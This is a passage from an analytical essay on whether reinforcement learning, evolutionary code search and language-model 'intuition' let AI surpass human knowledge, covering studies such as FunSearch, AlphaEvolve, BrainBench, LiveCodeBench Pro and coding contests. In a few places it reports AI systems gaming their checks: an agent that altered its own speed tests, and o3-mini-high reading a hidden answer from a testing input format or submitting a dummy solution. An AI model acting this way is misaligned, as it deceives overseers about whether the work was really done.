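Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores in mathematics, where the checker tests only the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the answers to six of the hardest competition problems the base model had solved. For five of the problems, at least one answer had valid reasoning. The sample is small, but the programming results show the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

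The narrowing did not appear on an easier set of 500 mathematics problems. With 256 tries per problem, models trained by each of the six methods solved 96.4 to 97.4 percent, against 96.2 percent for the base model, a difference of only a handful of problems. On the harder set, the losses grew as the model kept practising the same 2,000 problems, so too much repetition of too few problems may be part of the cause.

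These results are weaker evidence for the ceiling claim than they seem. They compare a trained model with its own base model, whose rarest answers could still be better than the best human ones. It's also unclear what it means for an ability to be "already there". Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct answer given enough tries. If a base model would need 10<sup>20</sup> tries to find a solution and the trained model needs ten, most people would say training had added something.

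*ProRL* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model solves if training runs much longer and includes more varied tasks. Longer training alone can't be enough, since it made Qwen2.5-7B's coverage worse. The choice of tasks probably matters more.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with tasks that no training text could have contained. They wrote 25 functions that each change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. If func_16 doubles every letter and func_2 reverses the string, then func_16("cat") gives "ccaatt" and func_2(func_16("cat")) gives "ttaacc".

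Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned what each function does on its own. The researchers then hid the definitions and trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions. They tested it on functions it had not practised combining.

The model's accuracy on problems with three functions rose from about 5 percent to 30 percent, and with four functions from 1 to 15 percent. A model that practised only single functions got about 90 percent of single-function problems right but almost none of the problems with three. Training in Sun and colleagues' tests also included no combined problems, which may explain why reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills did so little to improve results on problems that combined them.

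Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct answers. After training on the same two-function problems, the model reached only 15 percent on new ones, compared with 64 percent for reinforcement learning, and never passed 2.6 percent on three-function problems. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* compared the same two methods on a different task. Rejection fine-tuning produced many shortcuts, often invalid ones, whereas reinforcement learning concentrated on valid, reusable procedures.

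The skill also carried over to arithmetic. A model that had practised combining string functions solved 35 percent of three-number arithmetic puzzles. It first had to learn the basic arithmetic steps, but it had not practised combining them.

Yuan and colleagues think that Yue and colleagues' curves come partly from the choice of problems. If a base model can already solve most problems given enough tries, training is unlikely to teach it a new skill. A blog post about the experiment, also titled *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), reports that on problems with one function, and to a lesser extent with two, the base model caught up with the trained model as the number of tries grew, as it had for Yue and colleagues. On problems with three or more functions, the trained model stayed well ahead.

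The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already sometimes gets right, but this can make further successes possible. A model that learns to combine two functions reliably has a fair chance of combining three, much as a search that keeps each improvement can reach a program it would never find in one attempt. However, Yuan and colleagues' task is artificial, and their trained model still failed most problems with three functions. The skill it gained was also new only to the model, since any programmer already has it.

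*Select and Improve* (2026) describes its results as being in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. It used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had already seen examples with two parts. Without those examples, the training achieved nothing, even though the model could do each part separately. The findings may differ because Yuan and colleagues trained their model on two-part problems, which it could sometimes solve, whereas a model that starts with three parts may never succeed and so gets nothing to learn from.

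*Composition-RL* suggests that larger models, not just tiny ones, benefit from practising combined problems. After training on two-part problems, a model with 30 billion parameters solved 78 percent of three-part problems, compared with 58 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) takes the other side and calls its evidence "decisive". Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on single tries by 2.1 percentage points, but the base model solved more problems when both models had 64 tries at each problem. The test had only 30 problems, so the result adds little to what Yue and colleagues found with far more data.

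### How much of the work the model does

Another objection is that the checker and the search account for all of the system's success, and the model only supplies variations that any random process could supply. Researchers can test this with ablation experiments, in which they replace the model or remove other parts of the system.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues applied FunSearch to a problem that asks for the largest possible set of lists of numbers satisfying certain rules. A complete set has 3,003 members. With its usual model, Codey, FunSearch found a complete set in two of five runs, using up to about 2.5 million programs per run. With StarCoder, a weaker open model, it never found a complete set, but the sets it found were still large enough to improve on the earlier record for a related problem.

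They then replaced the model with a program that randomly inserted new operations, deleted old ones or swapped one variable for another. The researchers adjusted this procedure by hand so that it could in principle reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. Even after more than 50 million programs, every run was at least 240 members short of a complete set, and progress had stopped. So the model was necessary, at least for this problem. But the random version may have got as far as 92 percent of the way, which surprised the researchers and suggests that the rest of the system contributes a lot.

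FunSearch also started from a human-written outline that built the set one member at a time, so the model only had to write the function that determined which member to try next. No run succeeded without the outline, or when the researchers kept the outline but asked the model to improve the starting program every time, without showing it earlier successes.

Novikov and colleagues ran similar tests of AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication. Results were clearly worse when they used only a small model or gave the model the same starting program every time. By contrast, FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models. A better model may help only if the system gives it enough context and allows large enough changes.

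A much weaker model is enough for some problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) used a similar loop with an open model of 30 billion parameters. On two circle-packing problems, it slightly beat the scores that Novikov and colleagues had reported with much stronger models. On a hexagon-packing problem, where lower is better, it scored 4.028, compared with AlphaEvolve's 3.930, and switching to Google's Gemini models improved the score to 3.938. The search method also mattered. On one of the circle problems, a simpler version of the loop needed more than twice as many tests to match the full one.

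Past work can still help a system that has a checker. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) added a step in which the system looks up outside research before it proposes changes. On a task of predicting the properties of molecules, the score rose from 0.791 to 0.815 with this step, but only to 0.797 when the model relied on what it already knew.

*Position* (2026) removed parts of another system, in which one model improves an agent that runs on a different model. Removing the check on proposed changes did more damage than removing diagnosis, analysis or planning, because bad changes then accumulated.

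The objection is therefore right that a model alone would not have produced these results, but wrong that anything could have replaced it. A good model raises the chance that a proposal helps, perhaps from one in billions to one in hundreds, and the checker finds the proposals that do. Human inventors also rely on tests, and few people would credit the wind tunnel with inventing the Wright brothers' wings. Someone who only wants a faster program doesn't need to divide the credit between model and checker, but the division matters when judging the claim that models lack intuition.

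### Where the method stops working

Many problems have no automatic checker, which limits this approach. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can't take on tasks that need manual experiments. It can use a language model to judge ideas instead, but the team has not optimised it for this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that even where a checker exists, it usually measures only a narrow kind of quality.

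When a checker is flawed, a system that searches hard for a high score will also find ways to get one without solving the problem. The agent in Luu's account that altered its own speed tests is an extreme case. Yue and colleagues print a less obvious case as an example of correct reasoning. A base model had to work out how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the items listed. It added 195, 367, 562 and 900 and got 1,924, which is 100 too low. It then subtracted 805 where it should have subtracted 905. The two errors cancelled out, so the final answer of 73 was correct. A checker that checks only final answers would mark this answer correct, and reinforcement learning would make the faulty steps more likely along with the good ones.

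Researchers can close some of these gaps. When AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply matrices, the checker rounded each number in a method to the nearest whole or half before testing the method, so that one that was only approximately right could not pass. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers on recent workloads that had not been used in the search.

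The method also fails when there is no partial credit, as in some programming problems where a program with nine of the ten necessary ideas scores no better than an empty one.

Partial credit can also steer the system away from a better solution. For example, when a programmer adds a linked list to a cache, the code that keeps the list up to date slows the program down until another change makes use of the list. A system that rejects every slower program would never reach that second change. Keeping a varied store of programs helps, because some weaker ones survive long enough to be improved. The model can also propose both changes together. AlphaEvolve did worse on matrix multiplication when Novikov and colleagues let it change only one function instead of the whole file. But when several changes help only in combination, the checker can't guide the system towards them one at a time, so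 the model has to propose the whole combination without that guidance.

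## Whether language models have intuition

When a checker can't guide a search, the model has to judge what is worth trying. Sceptics say this takes intuition, which models lack. But people use "intuition" for at least three abilities, and the evidence differs for each.

### Three abilities with one name

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found AI research, thought intuition was recognition. In the 1970s, he and William Chase showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters put most of the pieces back correctly, while beginners managed only a few. When the pieces were arranged randomly, the masters lost nearly all of their advantage. Chase and Simon concluded that masters have learned many thousands of patterns from real games, and that a familiar pattern reminds them of a good move, much as a face reminds people of a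 name.

If Simon was right, people can acquire intuition in any field that has patterns to learn. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had spent years on opposite sides of the debate about expert judgement, published a joint paper on when to trust intuition. They agreed that it can be trusted only when the situation contains regular clues to what will happen and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead usually don't, however confident they feel.

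The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, used "intuition" to mean a skill that nobody can put into rules. A learner driver changes gear at a certain speed because the instructor said so, whereas an experienced driver responds to the engine and the road. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described a test in which the chess master Julio Kaplan had to add numbers read aloud at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. Kaplan held his own against a slightly weaker master, although he can hardly have had time to calculate his moves.

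Dreyfus mainly criticized programs that followed handwritten rules. Nobody writes such rules for a neural network, so that part of his argument doesn't apply to a language model. He also argued that human skill depends on having a body and caring how things turn out. This may well be true of driving or nursing, but finding a faster sorting routine doesn't seem to require either.

The remaining ability is insight, a sudden idea that makes an unfamiliar problem easy. In 1987 Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe had people rate every few seconds how close they felt to solving a problem. The ratings rose steadily for algebra problems, but for puzzles that require an insight they stayed low until just before the answer came.

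Other critics make the opposite complaint, that models have only intuition. The model in Chollet's example, which does sums by guessing from similar sums, has plenty of recognition in Simon's sense but lacks deliberate, step-by-step reasoning. The two complaints contradict each other only if both sides mean the same thing by "intuition". People who say that models have no intuition usually mean insight, or Dreyfus's kind of skill, while people who say that models have only intuition mean recognition.

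### Chess without looking ahead

Chess programs normally win by examining millions of possible continuations. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play without doing this. They had Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess programs, estimate the value of each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced up to 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates from the position alone. To play, the network rates each legal move once, and the program plays the highest-rated one without working through the opponent's replies.

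The best network played at grandmaster level against people. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a later study of chess and language models, gives its rating in fast games on Lichess as 2895. The network can't have memorised its moves, because nearly every game reaches new positions. It had learned to recognise roughly what a position is worth. This is what Simon meant by intuition, and Kaplan seems to have been doing the same thing while he added up numbers.

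The network learned from the estimates of an engine that plays far better than any person, and it did not surpass that engine, so the result does not help settle the ceiling claim. The source of the estimates hardly matters to the question about intuition, because people also develop their intuition by learning from stronger players. Billions of immediate, accurate estimates also meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions better than any human training could.

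The network has the same basic design as a language model but isn't one. Its success shows that a transformer can acquire this kind of judgement, but a chatbot may not have done so. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported that no known language model yet played at competition level by reasoning in words.

Judgement built on patterns should get worse when the patterns change, as it did for Chase and Simon's masters. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested this on a similar network. The network consistently chose legal moves in positions very unlike its training data and found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. It adapted to some extent to Chess960, which shuffles the starting squares of the main pieces, but was weaker there than programs that search.

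A network's judgement can also be better than a long search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, a program that combines a transformer with search. Leela had a losing position but built a fortress, a defence that the stronger side can't break, and the game ended in a draw. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still rated its advantage at +7. A rating of +3 corresponds to a chance of winning above 99 percent, and Stockfish's rating stayed above that level for more than 100 moves. This is one game, chosen because it was striking, and Leela's own search may partly explain the result. But the result is hard to explain if a network's judgement only approximates what a search would find.

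### Predicting which experiment will work

Researchers also use intuition to decide which experiments to run. This is closer to finding a new program, because there are always more ideas than time to test them.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from summaries of recent articles in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. For each summary, a neuroscientist or GPT-4 wrote a second version with a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases". Test-takers had to pick the real one. Human experts averaged 63 percent and language models 81 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

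Luo and colleagues measured how well each model predicted each version, word by word, and counted the better-predicted version as its choice. The models did not reason about the answer, so the test fits the definition of intuition as a quick judgement made without working through the steps. Luo and colleagues also looked for signs that the models had memorised the articles and found none. The models did much worse when given only the passages about results, so they must have been using the background and methods as well.

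*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* tested whether people could still contribute, using 100 of the machine-written cases and answers from 171 neuroscience experts. Combining the human and machine answers, weighted by confidence, consistently did better than the models alone. People and models apparently find different cases difficult, so a model's intuition is not just a stronger version of an expert's.

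Predicting which of two AI research ideas will work better is harder. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas that researchers had tried on the same sets of test problems. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance, even when they could look up related papers. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up papers too. On ideas about language processing, this system was right 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 48.9 percent for human experts. It was right 77 percent of the time on the full set of test pairs and about 64 percent on unpublished ideas.

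The most surprising result is that the experts did no better than chance. Kahneman and Klein's conditions may explain this. A researcher may test only a few ideas a year, wait months for each result, and rarely learn how the rejected ideas would have done. The trained system got clear feedback on thousands of pairs. Because it beat chance, the descriptions must contain some regular clues, which people could perhaps also learn with similar practice. The system is still wrong about a third of the time, so its predictions are only modestly reliable.

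Newer studies also find that practice with outcomes matters more than general ability. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained on past results from public leaderboards matched or beat the leading general-purpose models at picking the better idea. The study did not test how much this would help researchers choose what to work on next.

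*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested how well language models could rank untried changes by how much they would help. It used more than 2,600 records of experiments on training and running AI models, which had taken over 171,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Giving a language model knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting improved the match between its ranking and the real one by 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. When an automated research system could test only a fixed number of changes, this knowledge raised the best improvement it found by 15.8 percent, and knowledge from other settings raised it by 11.6 percent. Across 13 language models, adding such knowledge could help more than switching models or having the same model reason for longer.

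This is recognition built from experience, and models plainly have it or can acquire it. But in these tests, models mostly choose between ideas that someone else has proposed. A good average score could also hide failures on the few results that overturn what a field expects, which are the cases Felin and Holweg's argument is about. If there had been a BrainBench for aeronautics in 1900, it would have been full of failed flying machines, and a model could have scored well on it while rejecting the Wright brothers' design.

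### Programming problems that turn on one observation

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, June 2025) is the closest test of insight in programming. It contained 584 problems from leading programming contests. The researchers collected each problem as soon as it appeared, before anyone had published a solution. Medallists from international contests then labelled each type of problem by what makes it difficult.

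A knowledge-heavy problem is easy for someone who knows the right technique. In one example, the solver must find the fewest digits to change in a string of 0s and 1s so that it appears somewhere inside a longer one. The strings can be up to a million digits long, so comparing them directly at every position takes too long, but a standard method, the fast Fourier transform, counts the mismatches for all positions at once.

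A logic-heavy problem takes careful derivation. In the example, a program has to count the ways to divide a list of numbers into groups so that the gaps between each group's largest and smallest numbers add up to no more than a given total. No step is very surprising, but the programmer has to choose what to keep track of and work out how each new number changes it.

An observation-heavy problem becomes easy after one short insight. Zheng and colleagues' example is the Colouring Game. Alice and Bob start with a row of up to 500,000 red and blue cells and take turns painting two neighbouring cells white, with Alice going first. Alice's pair must include at least one red cell, and Bob's at least one blue cell. Whoever can't move loses. The program has to work out who wins if both play perfectly.

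Each player does best to take a mixed pair, one red cell and one blue, because this also uses up one of the opponent's cells. Both colours lose one cell, so the move doesn't change who has more. Once the mixed pairs are gone, the players can only use up their own cells, one at a time, so the player with more cells wins.

If the numbers are equal, both players have the same number of moves left when the mixed pairs run out. The player whose turn it is then will run out first, so the outcome depends on who takes the last mixed pair.

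Mixed pairs occur only in stretches where the colours alternate, such as red, blue, red, blue. Taking a pair from a stretch of length *n* leaves two shorter stretches, of lengths *i* and *n* − 2 − *i*. A standard result in game theory, the Sprague-Grundy theorem, gives each stretch a value:

*SG*(*n*) = mex { *SG*(*i*) ⊕ *SG*(*n* − 2 − *i*) }, for *i* from 0 to *n* − 2.

Here ⊕ means adding two numbers in binary without carrying, and "mex" is the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that is missing from the set. (The paper prints "max" by mistake.) Stretches of length 0 and 1 contain no pair, so their value is 0. Stretches of length 2 and 3 have value 1. With length 4, taking a pair from the end leaves a stretch of length 2, with value 1, and taking the middle pair leaves two single cells, which combine to 0. The smallest number missing from {0, 1} is 2, so *SG*(4) = 2. The program combines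 the values of all the stretches with ⊕, and Alice wins unless the result is 0.

For example, in the row red, blue, red, blue, Alice takes the middle pair. No mixed pair remains, so Bob and Alice each use their last cell, and then Bob can't move.

Calculating the values up to length 500,000 directly would mean checking around 125 billion combinations, far too many for the one-second time limit. But anyone who prints the first few hundred values can see that they repeat every 34 steps from length 100 onwards. The program can calculate the early values and look up the rest, and the whole solution fits in 20 lines.

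This solution is elegant, but the problem can be solved without insight. A programmer could derive the rule about mixed pairs step by step, then find the repetition by writing a slow program and looking at its output. Someone could also already know the answer, because Richard Guy and Cedric Smith published the repeating values in 1956 for this game of removing neighbouring pairs, which mathematicians call Dawson's Kayles. The medallists' label describes what makes the problem hard for a contestant, and a model may overcome that difficulty in a different way.

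### How models did in 2025

None of the 20 models that Zheng and colleagues tested solved any of the hard problems. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 53.5 percent of the medium problems and 83.1 percent of the easy ones on its first try. The models could not run their programs before submitting them.

The zero is less damning than it looks. LiveCodeBench Pro rates models on the scale that the contest website Codeforces uses for people. On this scale, a contestant with rating *r* solves a problem of difficulty *d* with probability

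1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*d* − *r*)/400</sup>).

The model o4-mini-high had a rating of 2116, which put it in the top 1.5 percent of human contestants. Hard problems have a difficulty above 3000. The rating formula gives the model a 0.6 percent chance of solving a problem at exactly 3000, and a 0.2 percent chance at 3200. A person with the same rating would also have solved almost none of the hard problems. The models were well below the best humans, but their score on hard problems was no evidence that they lacked something ordinary strong contestants have.

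The results by type of problem are more relevant. Zheng and colleagues compared the types by rating because raw success rates mislead. The model o4-mini-high solved 75 percent of two-pointer problems, which involve moving two markers along a list, but only 37 percent of problems on segment trees, a complicated way of storing data. The segment tree problems were so much harder that its rating was still higher on them, at 2495 compared with 1923 for two pointers.

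On combinatorics, dynamic programming and segment trees, o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level. Most models had ratings below 1500 on game theory and on greedy, constructive and ad hoc problems, all of which the medallists counted as observation-heavy. (A greedy program takes whichever option looks best at each step, and the hard part is finding a rule for "best" that works.) Human ratings varied much less across problem types. This is the best evidence that the models of early 2025 were short of insight in particular and not just weaker in general.

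The categories are less clear-cut than this suggests. The medallists labelled binary search as observation-heavy, but the paper's discussion of the results lists it among the logic-heavy types on which models did well. Interactive problems, in which a program has to ask questions to discover hidden information, brought o4-mini-high's rating down to about 1500. But on one of these problems, a related model, o3-mini-high, did not really attempt a solution. In one try it wrote a program to read the hidden answer from an input format meant for testing, and in another it gave a dummy solution after less than a minute. A low rating on such problems is therefore better evidence of giving up than of a lack of insight.

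Contest organisers may also have lowered the scores by choosing problems that are difficult for models. Zheng and colleagues suspect that organisers had begun to do this, to discourage cheating, when the rating of o4-mini-high fell from a peak above 2300 to around 1900 in the most recent contests.

The medallists also examined 125 failed submissions by o3-mini and 125 by people with similar ratings. The model made 34 more errors in the algorithm's logic than people did, and 25 fewer in implementing it. Only people made mistakes in setting up variables or formatting input and output. The model also had 45 more programs fail on the examples printed in the problem, but people can run those examples before they submit and o3-mini could not.

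This comparison fits the complaint that the model had worse ideas, but comparing it with people of the same rating partly guarantees that result. If two contestants have the same rating and one makes fewer coding mistakes, that one must make more mistakes of some other kind. The comparison therefore shows that o3-mini had worse ideas than people who code less reliably. It doesn't show that the model's ideas were worse than those of the average contestant, whose rating is far lower.

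Zheng and colleagues compared versions of the same models with and without long reasoning. Reasoning raised DeepSeek's rating by nearly 1,400 points in combinatorics and by about 700 on segment trees. It helped little on most observation-heavy problem types, and Claude did slightly worse with it in game theory. They wondered whether reasoning is unsuited to such problems or whether models need to reach some threshold before it helps.

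Extra attempts helped more, raising o4-mini's rating at its medium setting from 1793 with one try to 2334 with ten. Three of the five problem types that gained most were observation-heavy: game theory, greedy and case work (splitting a problem into cases without missing any). On these, a model can often guess a rule without proving it, so more attempts give it more chances to guess correctly. Hard problems remained unsolved at every number of attempts tested.

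### Scores since then

Those results are now out of date. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for newer models on problems from the first two quarters of 2025, and *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), 2026) gives one for the third quarter. The table shows the percentage of hard problems solved.

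| Model | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (high) | 0 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 0 | 0 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.9 | 7.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 | 23.1 | 33 |

These sets are very small. The first two percentages match one problem out of 17 and three out of 13, and the last is five out of 15. GPT-5.2 may have seen solutions to some of the older problems in training, but it did worst on the oldest set, the opposite of what memorisation would produce.

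The progress surprised people who follow the field. In late 2025, FRI asked a panel of experts to forecast the best score on the hard problems. The median forecast was 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. According to a note below FRI's article, earlier models had solved three of the 15 problems between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no earlier model had.

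Overall ratings have risen too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page lists a LiveCodeBench Pro rating of 2887 for that model, up from 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro. By the formula above, a contestant rated 2887 would solve about one in three problems of difficulty 3000 and one in seven of difficulty 3200.

The Decoder gives GPT-5.2 a rating of 2393 on the same test. A person with that rating would have at most a 3 percent chance of solving each of the 15 hard problems and would probably solve none, but GPT-5.2 solved five. The rating and the score on hard problems may come from different settings, but if they are comparable, the model solved some of the hardest problems while failing others that people find much easier. Zheng and colleagues' models were uneven in the same way, so a model that solves very hard problems may still fail a simple one that needs an unusual idea.

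Nobody seems to have published the 2026 models' scores broken down by Zheng and colleagues' problem types, so it is unclear whether models are still weak on observation-heavy problems. The nearest substitute is *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026), which tested two models on 45 problems in each of seven groups. GPT-4o, from 2024, did worst on greedy problems, solving 28.9 percent of them and 42.2 percent of those that mainly test careful coding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64.4 percent of both. Its results across the seven groups ranged only from 60.0 to 68.9 percent, a difference of four problems.

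On this evidence, the gap has closed for greedy problems of moderate difficulty. But these are raw success rates, which Zheng and colleagues showed can mislead. Claude also solved only 28.6 percent of the hard problems across all groups. Results for older and open models are weaker. In *InteractBench* (2026), whose problems are interactive, models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1 solved at most 4 percent of the hard greedy problems on the first try.

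### What a score says about insight

A contest score measures only whether a program works, so it doesn't show whether the idea came suddenly or after hours of trying things out. A model can try out many ideas. In Zheng and colleagues' test, o4-mini-high averaged about 24,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, while GPT-4.5, which answers without long reasoning, averaged fewer than 1,000. GPT-4.5 solved 27 percent of the easy problems and none of the medium ones.

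These figures count against the complaint that models have only fast pattern recognition. If that were true, long reasoning should have made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, solved 17 percent of the easy problems without it and 37 percent with it. In contests, at least, the models of 2025 were poor at quick answers and did much better when they could reason at length.

A model can use programs to do some of the work that contestants do by insight. Zheng and colleagues note that a model with access to a computer can solve small cases of a problem by brute force and look for patterns in the results, which is how one would find the repetition in the Colouring Game. Yang and colleagues' model solved 27.6 percent of the medium problems from the second quarter of 2025 without such access and 36.8 percent with it. To reach a gold-medal score on an international olympiad's problems,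 it wrote up to 2,000 programs for each part of a problem, using the judge's verdicts on earlier programs to improve later ones. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) also uses repeated refinement.

A high score is therefore weak evidence of insight in Metcalfe and Wiebe's sense. It does show some ability to judge what is worth trying, because even long reasoning can cover only a tiny share of the possible combinations of techniques. If a model spends 500 tokens on each idea, it can try only 48 ideas in 24,000 tokens. A high score is weaker evidence of this ability when the system gets thousands of attempts and feedback on each.

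A low score is also hard to interpret, because the model may have missed the insight, or it may have had the right idea and then made a coding mistake or given up. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) pairs 83 contest problems with plain-language explanations by the people who set or tested them, so researchers can examine a model's idea separately from its program. Comparing the first ideas of models and human contestants, before either has worked through the problem, would measure intuition much more directly than a contest result does.

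## Programming contests against the best human contestants

In a contest, a system and strong programmers get the same new problems and the same amount of time. How a win bears on the ceiling claim depends on how much the organisers already know about the answers.

### Exact answers and best attempts

In an algorithm contest, a program has to give exactly the right answer to every test within a limit on running time. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an annual contest for school students, sets six problems over two five-hour sessions. Each problem is worth 100 points, split between subtasks, so a correct but slow program earns part of the score. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours, and a program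 has to pass every hidden test to earn anything.

Problem setters need their own correct solutions to prepare the tests. A system that wins an algorithm contest has therefore beaten the contestants but at best matched the human state of the art, even on problems no contestant solved. It might write a faster program than the setters did, but the contest doesn't award points for that.

In a heuristic contest, nobody knows the best possible answer. *ALE-Bench* (2025), a collection of past problems from the Japanese contest site AtCoder, describes these contests as posing hard optimization problems, such as routing and scheduling. Each program's plans are scored, and the highest total score wins. The winner holds the best recorded solution for now, but that record may be only a few hours old, and perhaps only a dozen people have tried to set it.

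### Contests with exact answers

The team from St. Petersburg State University won the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, solving 11 of the 12 problems, according to the final scoreboard (ICPC, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system solved all 12. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last after nine submissions. No human team had solved that problem, though its setters had.

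OpenAI's results at the IOI also improved quickly. Its 2024 system narrowly missed a bronze medal, and its 2025 system outscored all but five of the 330 contestants.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* reports that in August 2026 a system from the chip company Nvidia scored 535.4 points out of 600, while the best student scored 498.27 and a gold medal required 361.12. The system worked on the problems during the contest, before their public release, so its training text can't have contained the answers. It had no internet access and the same limits on time and submissions as the students.

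For each problem, the system worked in five rounds. In each of the first four, it wrote 200 programs, grouped similar ones and submitted one from each of ten groups. The scores on each subtask then guided the next round. In the last round, it wrote 1,000 programs, ran them on test inputs it had generated, and submitted the ten that ranked highest. It wrote 1,800 programs per problem and 10,800 over the whole contest. A version of the model averaged about 84,000 tokens per attempt on the previous year's problems. At that length, the whole contest would have taken around 900 million tokens.

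The system outscored the students more because it made many attempts and received scores for them than because of the model's ability on a single try. Nvidia's researchers had trained the model to imitate solutions by another model, GLM-5.2. With one attempt per problem on the 2025 IOI, GLM-5.2 earned 66.0 percent of the points and Nvidia's model earned 59.4 percent. The contest version, which Nvidia had compressed so that it could write faster, earned 52.8 percent. On single tries, then, Nvidia's model stayed below the model it imitated, as the ceiling claim would predict.

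Partial credit also helped the system improve its programs. In an earlier version, revising programs in response to subtask scores raised the average result on the 2025 IOI problems from 344 to 502 points over five rounds. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where an incomplete solution earns nothing, the same version went from solving 9.0 problems to 9.6 after two rounds and then stopped improving.

Weaker systems also depend on revision. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which studies ways of giving a model feedback on its faulty programs, reports that the expected score on the IOI 2026 problems rose from 240 before any revision to 357 after one round and 385 after four. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), an AI solver that submitted one program at a time without feedback scored below the average contestant on all but one of the IOI problems tested.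 It beat the average on that problem by 28.6 points. The contestants could revise and resubmit, so this comparison is weak evidence of what the solver could have scored under contest rules.

The IOI's top scorer is only the best of a few hundred school students. The AtCoder World Tour Finals are a harder test, because the 12 finalists in each division are among the best programmers in the world. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models were not good enough to enter the algorithm division in 2025. In July 2026, an OpenAI system solved all five of that division's problems within the seven hours and scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best human.

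The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, says that problems in this division take a lot of thought but relatively little code. In that respect they resemble the observation-heavy problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, on which the models of early 2025 did badly. The OpenAI system solved problems A, B and C quickly. After two hours and several attempts, it had not solved D or E. It solved D after about three hours and E some time later. Psyho thought this was a change from earlier systems, which found a solution either quickly or not at all.

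Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, told viewers that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. He described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it that lets it use more computing power. It had no internet access. He also said that OpenAI could not have solved most of the five problems six months earlier.

No human finalist solved problem C or E, but at least one solved D. The system had more trouble with D than with C. If it had only learned to imitate how contestants think, it should have got stuck on the same problems they did. This is a single contest, but the result fits models' uneven performance in other tests.

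### Contests where nobody knows the best answer

A human still won the heuristic division of AtCoder's world finals in 2025. Psyho, a former OpenAI employee, scored about 1.812 trillion points in ten hours. An OpenAI model scored about 1.655 trillion and beat the other 11 finalists. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) puts the margin between first and second at about 9.5 percent. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* says that the model ran without human help under the same rules as the finalists. OpenAI did not say which model it was, but heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) calls it specially adapted.

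The first win came that December, when Sakana AI's ALE-Agent finished ahead of 804 people in a smaller event, the four-hour AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058. Each program had to plan purchases over 500 steps for a business in which some machines make apples and others make more machines.

A greedy program can do badly at this. In a simplified version, suppose an apple machine makes one apple per step and a builder makes one apple machine per step. Over 500 steps, the apple machine produces 500 apples. The builder's machines produce

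0 + 1 + 2 + … + 499 = 124,750,

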